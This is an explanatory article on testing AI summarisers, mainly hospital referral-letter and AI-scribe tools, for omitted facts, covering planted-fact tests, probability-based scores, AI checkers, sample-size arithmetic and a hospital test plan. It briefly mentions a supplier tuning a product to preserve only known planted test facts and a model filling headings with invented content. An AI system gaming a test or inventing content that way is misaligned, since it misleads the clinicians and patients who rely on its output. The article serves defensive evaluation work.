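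The test also covers only the decision the readers make. A surgeon sorting letters by urgency may not need to know about a penicillin allergy, so its absence from the summary would go unnoticed until the day of the operation. If readers skim the full letters, they may miss the same facts that the summaries leave out, and the two groups will agree despite the omissions.

### Planting facts

A rare fact may not appear in 200 ordinary letters, so the tester can insert one into a copy of a letter, run the summariser and check whether the summary includes it. Researchers used the same method with artificial features in MRI scans.

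A summariser that keeps a fact in one place may lose it in another, so the tester should vary at least three things.

- Position: the fact may come in the first line, in the middle of a long history or after the signature.
- Wording: "allergic to penicillin" is easy to recognise, while "came out in hives on amoxicillin as a child" takes some medical knowledge.
- Rarity: a model has seen countless penicillin allergies, but few patients whose brother nearly died under anaesthetic.

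*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, shows how to test whether omissions depend on position in a document. The researchers placed five codes in long web pages, at about 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the way through. They generated each code from a secret key, the page's identity and the code's location, so an agent could not guess it. A code in the agent's answer therefore shows that this part of the page got through. They also produced the same text in eight document formats. This is worth copying because a summariser may handle a typed letter well but lose half of a scanned one.

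A medical fact planted to test a summariser should suit the patient and match the style of the letter. A random code is a poor substitute because the summariser may drop it as clutter or keep it for looking odd.

The letter must also not already contain the fact. Fox and colleagues had a related problem when they removed facts from medical notes to see whether AI reviewers would notice. Of the 1,791 facts they mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of the results. Most of the rest still contained the fact in some form or no longer read naturally.

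Somebody then has to check whether the summary kept the planted fact. Searching for the word "penicillin" is not enough, because it would miss "amoxicillin causes hives" and accept "no penicillin allergy". The tester should also summarise the original letter, which lacks the planted fact. If that summary mentions the fact too, the summariser is making it up. Comparing the two summaries can also show whether adding the fact made the summariser drop another one, which is likely under a strict length limit.

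Planting facts in the source material is easy to repeat, and the tester knows which ones the output should include. But it can only test for facts that somebody thought to plant. A supplier who knows the list of planted facts can also tune the product to preserve only those, so a buyer should keep the list private and change it between tests.

### Changing one fact

A tester can also alter a fact already in the source. In Mr Shah's letter, the tester might replace the blood clot with a broken wrist, leave everything else alone and summarise both versions. If neither summary mentions either event, the summariser has dropped that sentence. Each version needs several runs because the wording can vary between them. The study of care records used the same method when it swapped gender, a detail that should have made no difference.

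Karkehabadi and colleagues developed a version that keeps the summary fixed. They measure how probable a language model finds the same summary with the original source and with the altered one. For a source X and a summary S made up of T tokens, s₁ to s_T, the measure is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ_t log p(s_t | X, s₁, …, s_{t−1}).

This is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, when the model predicts each one from the source and the tokens before it. If X′ is the source with one fact replaced, the effect of the replacement is

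Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

If a summary states the fact, it fits the altered source badly, so Δ should be large. If it omits the fact, it should fit both sources about equally well, so Δ should be near zero. The omission score is −Δ, averaged over up to three replacements.

Suppose a 20-token summary says "three quarters". The model gives "quarters" a probability of 0.5 with the original source and 0.05 when the source says "two thirds" instead. If no other token's probability changes, Δ = ln(0.5/0.05)/20, or about 0.115. In a 200-token summary, the same change would give only about 0.012, so the signal from a single fact gets weaker as summaries get longer.

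The researchers tested COVERAGE-TRACE on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary stated a chosen fact, and the other was the same except for an edit that removed the fact, often by making it vaguer. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did the scoring.

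| Version of the test | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Average of up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| One replacement | 0.713–0.779 |
| Deleting the fact from the source | 0.731–0.787 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Using replacements meant for other examples | 0.533–0.553 |
| After correction for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The fourth and fifth rows are close to chance, so the score responds to the chosen fact, not to just any change in the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as a single replacement.

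The last row shows the most serious problem. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning also makes the summary less probable, because the summary's words no longer match the source's. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect on the 76 pairs for which they had a usable paraphrase and subtracted it. The fairest comparison is probably with the single-replacement row, and even then most of the test's advantage over chance disappears. So the test was largely detecting shared wording, and a good summary that rewords the source might look as if it had omitted the fact.

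An automatic audit also found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding those pairs made little difference (0.749–0.821). The best of the other methods in the comparison scored 0.640. But none of these methods used a leading language model, and a tester who already knows which fact to look for could just ask one whether the summary states it.

The method measures whether the summary depends on one particular fact, without a person having to judge the wording. The tester still has to choose the fact, and the method needs token probabilities, which not every model provides. For most buyers, it is simpler to run the summariser on both versions and read the results.

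### Asking a language model what is missing

The easiest test to set up is to give a language model the source and the output and ask it what is missing. Models did poorly at this in 2025 on *AbsenceBench*, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, even when the output was an exact copy of the source apart from the omissions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, scored 95.4 out of 100 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on changes to computer code.

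Reasoning helped a little, but the models that used it often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. The researchers suspect that these models were reconstructing the original. In a follow-up test, all three models found more missing lines in poems when the instruction came before the two documents instead of after them.

Nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on the benchmark from *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Its public leaderboard still has Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences but only 23 to 45 on code, where it listed many lines that weren't missing. The two easier parts of the benchmark are therefore close to solved,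 and the newest models may well do better on code too.

Even high scores wouldn't settle the matter, because the benchmark doesn't test reworded text. A related test with images suggests that the weakness has persisted since the 2025 models. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of the object in 452 pictures and asked nine models whether the part was visible. All nine missed the same 73 removals, and only 72 were detected by all nine. Human annotators answered 97.6% correctly.

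Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single planted error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They tried eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes. When the error was an addition or alteration, the model scored the faulty note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

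Judging a single note, as a hospital must, is harder still. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found much the same with medical chatbots, where models separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.66.

Splitting the question into steps helped, because a model that first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one always has something specific to search for. Fox and colleagues implemented this method in two ways.

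| | Separate steps for listing and checking | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and how serious it is | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more and costs a tenth as much, but a doctor who gets only a low score has to reread the whole transcript. The same prompt gave similar results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagging 34.4% of the notes with omissions and 6.4% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues report that doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught a similar share of the planted omissions, about a quarter to a third.

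Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. In most of these cases, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Someone who reads only the section with the omission still won't see the fact, so a tester may need to check each section separately.

The settings also didn't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the single prompt flagged 44.2% of those that an earlier review had passed. The earlier review may have missed omissions in some of these. After the researchers chose a new threshold for the scribe notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

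Before relying on a checker, a hospital should plant omissions in its own documents and test whether the checker finds them. Chen and colleagues vetted AI-written tests for computer code in a similar way, discarding any test that rejected a program they knew to be correct. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less. Only 5–39% of the tests survived, which suggests that most had been unreliable.

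### How many tests are enough

If a summariser loses a certain kind of fact at a rate r, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Ontario's evaluators gave each AI scribe two recordings. A system that drops a given fact from 10% of its notes would pass two such tests 81% of the time (0.9²).

Turning the formula round gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n tests without a failure. With 95% confidence, this is the rate at which such a run of passes would have only a 5% chance:

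(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

| Tests, all passed | Chance of this if the true rate is 10% | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 78% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% | 1.0% |

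If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take a total of about 475 tests with no further failures.

The result applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If the 300 planted facts were spread evenly over five positions, each position had only 60 tests, and the upper limit on the omission rate at any one position is about 5%. A summariser could lose one in 25 of the facts at the end of a letter and still pass.

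The tests also have to be independent. Planting ten facts in each of 30 letters makes 300 tests, but a badly scanned letter might lose all ten. If the results within a letter have a correlation ρ, then m tests per letter are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 tests are worth 300/3.7, or about 81, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.7%. Fox and colleagues allowed for this by treating each consultation as the unit in their comparisons, even though it might have supplied several notes. Running one letter through the summariser 300 times is worse, because it shows only how much the model varies on that letter.

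The arithmetic also assumes that the tester notices every failure, which is reasonable for a planted fact because the tester knows what to look for. But if a checker catches only 37% of omissions and finds none in 300 summaries, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 1% to 2.7% (1%/0.37). For clinicians who catch about half of omissions, the bound would be 2%.

### Sampling in live use

Testing before launch isn't enough, because both the letters and the products change. When Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, none gave a version number they could record. A hospital in the same position can't tell from the product when its test results have gone out of date, so it has to keep testing after launch.

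The sample should be random. If staff choose which summaries to check, they will tend to pick the ones that look wrong, and a summary with an omission often looks fine. The hospital also has to draw the sample before it deletes the sources.

Drawing extra cases from the riskiest groups, such as very long letters, can make the sample more useful. Suppose long letters make up 10% of all letters but half of the sample, and reviewers find omissions in 8% of the summaries of long letters and 1% of the others. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%. A simple average of the sample would give 4.5%.

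Reviewers should also agree on what counts as one error. In the audit of AI scribes, an AI panel confirmed 618 of 5,898 possible errors, but many of the 618 described the same mistake in different words. Fox and colleagues estimated that there were about 265 distinct errors using one grouping method and between 352 and 529 using another.

Complaints can't replace checking a sample of summaries, because an omission leads to a complaint only if someone notices a consequence, connects it with the summary and reports it. Suppose 10,000 summaries contain 200 harmful omissions, and 20% of these have an effect that someone notices. If staff trace a quarter of those effects to the summary and report half of the cases they trace, the hospital receives five complaints.

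Complaints also give a misleading picture of which errors are most common, because distortions are easier to notice than omissions. A doctor can spot the wrong drug just by reading the summary. If the same 10,000 summaries contain 50 distortions, and staff notice 60% of them and report half of those, the hospital receives 15 complaints about distortions. Its records would then show three times as many distortions as omissions, even though the summaries contained four times as many omissions as distortions.

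### A separate pass mark for omissions

A combined score lets good results elsewhere offset omissions. The summary of Mr Shah's letter gets 100% for faithfulness and 80% for coverage, so it averages 90%, which sounds like a pass. Official tests have had the same problem. An AI scribe could pass in Ontario with no points for accuracy, and an asylum summary can still pass with a low score for relevance.

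Coverage also needs more than a minimum average. In Fox and colleagues' tests, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with a planted omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the figure. When they instead used the same results to flag any note missing a critical fact, they caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6% using the average, at the same rate of false alarms. CARE's limit on missed omissions is also an average.

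*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical benchmarks, recommends that a safety-critical omission should cap the total score, however good the rest of the answer is. It cites a study in which models covered most low-stakes items, such as administrative ones, but often left out urgent actions, such as sending a patient to emergency care.

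Faithfulness errors still need a separate limit, because a supplier under pressure to reduce omissions could have its model fill every heading, even with invented content.

### A test plan for a referral-letter summariser

Suppose a hospital wants software that condenses family doctors' referral letters, which average two pages, to about 100 words. Consultants would use the summaries to decide how urgent each patient is, which clinic to book and what to prepare.

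The hospital begins by asking consultants, nurses and anaesthetists which facts would change what they do. They choose eight critical kinds of fact: possible signs of cancer, rapidly worsening symptoms, blood-thinning drugs, severe allergies, past blood clots, problems with anaesthetics, pregnancy and implanted devices such as pacemakers. The hospital writes down its pass marks before anyone runs the software.

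For the planted-fact test, staff copy 480 real letters and add one critical fact to each copy. Eight kinds of fact, five positions and three wordings make 120 combinations, and each combination goes into four letters. Software summarises every letter with and without the added fact. Two clinicians who know what staff added check whether it is in the summary and note any false statement about the eight kinds of fact.

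The hospital allows one lost fact in the 480. A summariser that loses 1% of critical facts would pass about 5% of the time, while one that loses 0.1% would pass 92%. A test that allowed no failures in 300 letters would pass the first summariser about as rarely, but it would reject the second about a quarter of the time. If two of the lost facts have the same position or wording, the supplier can start looking for the cause there.

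Next, staff make two new versions of each of another 100 letters. In one they change an existing detail, for example from "six weeks" to "six months", and in the other they only reword it, as "a month and a half". They then summarise the original and both new versions. The summary's meaning should change when the detail is changed but not when it is reworded. This test has no pass mark, and staff use it to find details that the summariser turns into something vague like "recent".

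The reader comparison uses 240 new letters and 12 consultants. For each letter, two consultants read the full text, a third reads only the summary, and all three rate the case's urgency. Each consultant reads 40 letters and 20 summaries, which takes about three hours at four minutes per letter and one minute per summary. If the summary reader rates the case less urgent than both of the others do, a panel compares the summary with the letter. The comparison includes too few letters to measure a small rise in disagreement, but it may reveal a ninth kind of critical fact. If it does, staff plant that kind too.

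| Stage | Number of letters | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts, omissions | 480 | Two or more lost facts |
| Planted facts, distortions | The same 480 | Two or more false statements about a critical fact |
| Changed details | 100 | None; staff report the results to the supplier |
| Reader comparison | 240 | Any omission that the panel thinks would have delayed urgent care |

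After launch, a keyword search picks out the letters that mention a critical fact, and staff choose 100 of them at random every month. They add 30 letters from the rest, because the search will miss unusual wordings. A clinician lists the critical facts in each letter before opening the summary, so the summary can't influence the list. The hospital keeps every letter for at least a year.

The software is suspended if the clinician finds two lost facts among the 300 keyword letters from any three months. The chance of this happening in a given three months is about 80% if the true rate of loss has risen to 1%, but only 4% if the rate is 0.1%. If the clinician overlooks half of the lost facts, the 80% falls to 44%, so a second clinician should repeat part of the review.

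An AI checker can also review every summary, but only after staff have tried it on summaries from the planted-fact test with critical facts deliberately removed. When it flags a summary, a consultant goes back to the letter. A summary with no flag doesn't count as having passed, and the checker plays no part in the decision to launch.

The contract requires the supplier to announce every change to the model or its instructions. After each announcement, the hospital repeats the planted-fact test with new letters and new wordings. Staff also rerun 20 of the old test letters every week and look for a sudden difference in the summaries, in case a change goes unannounced.
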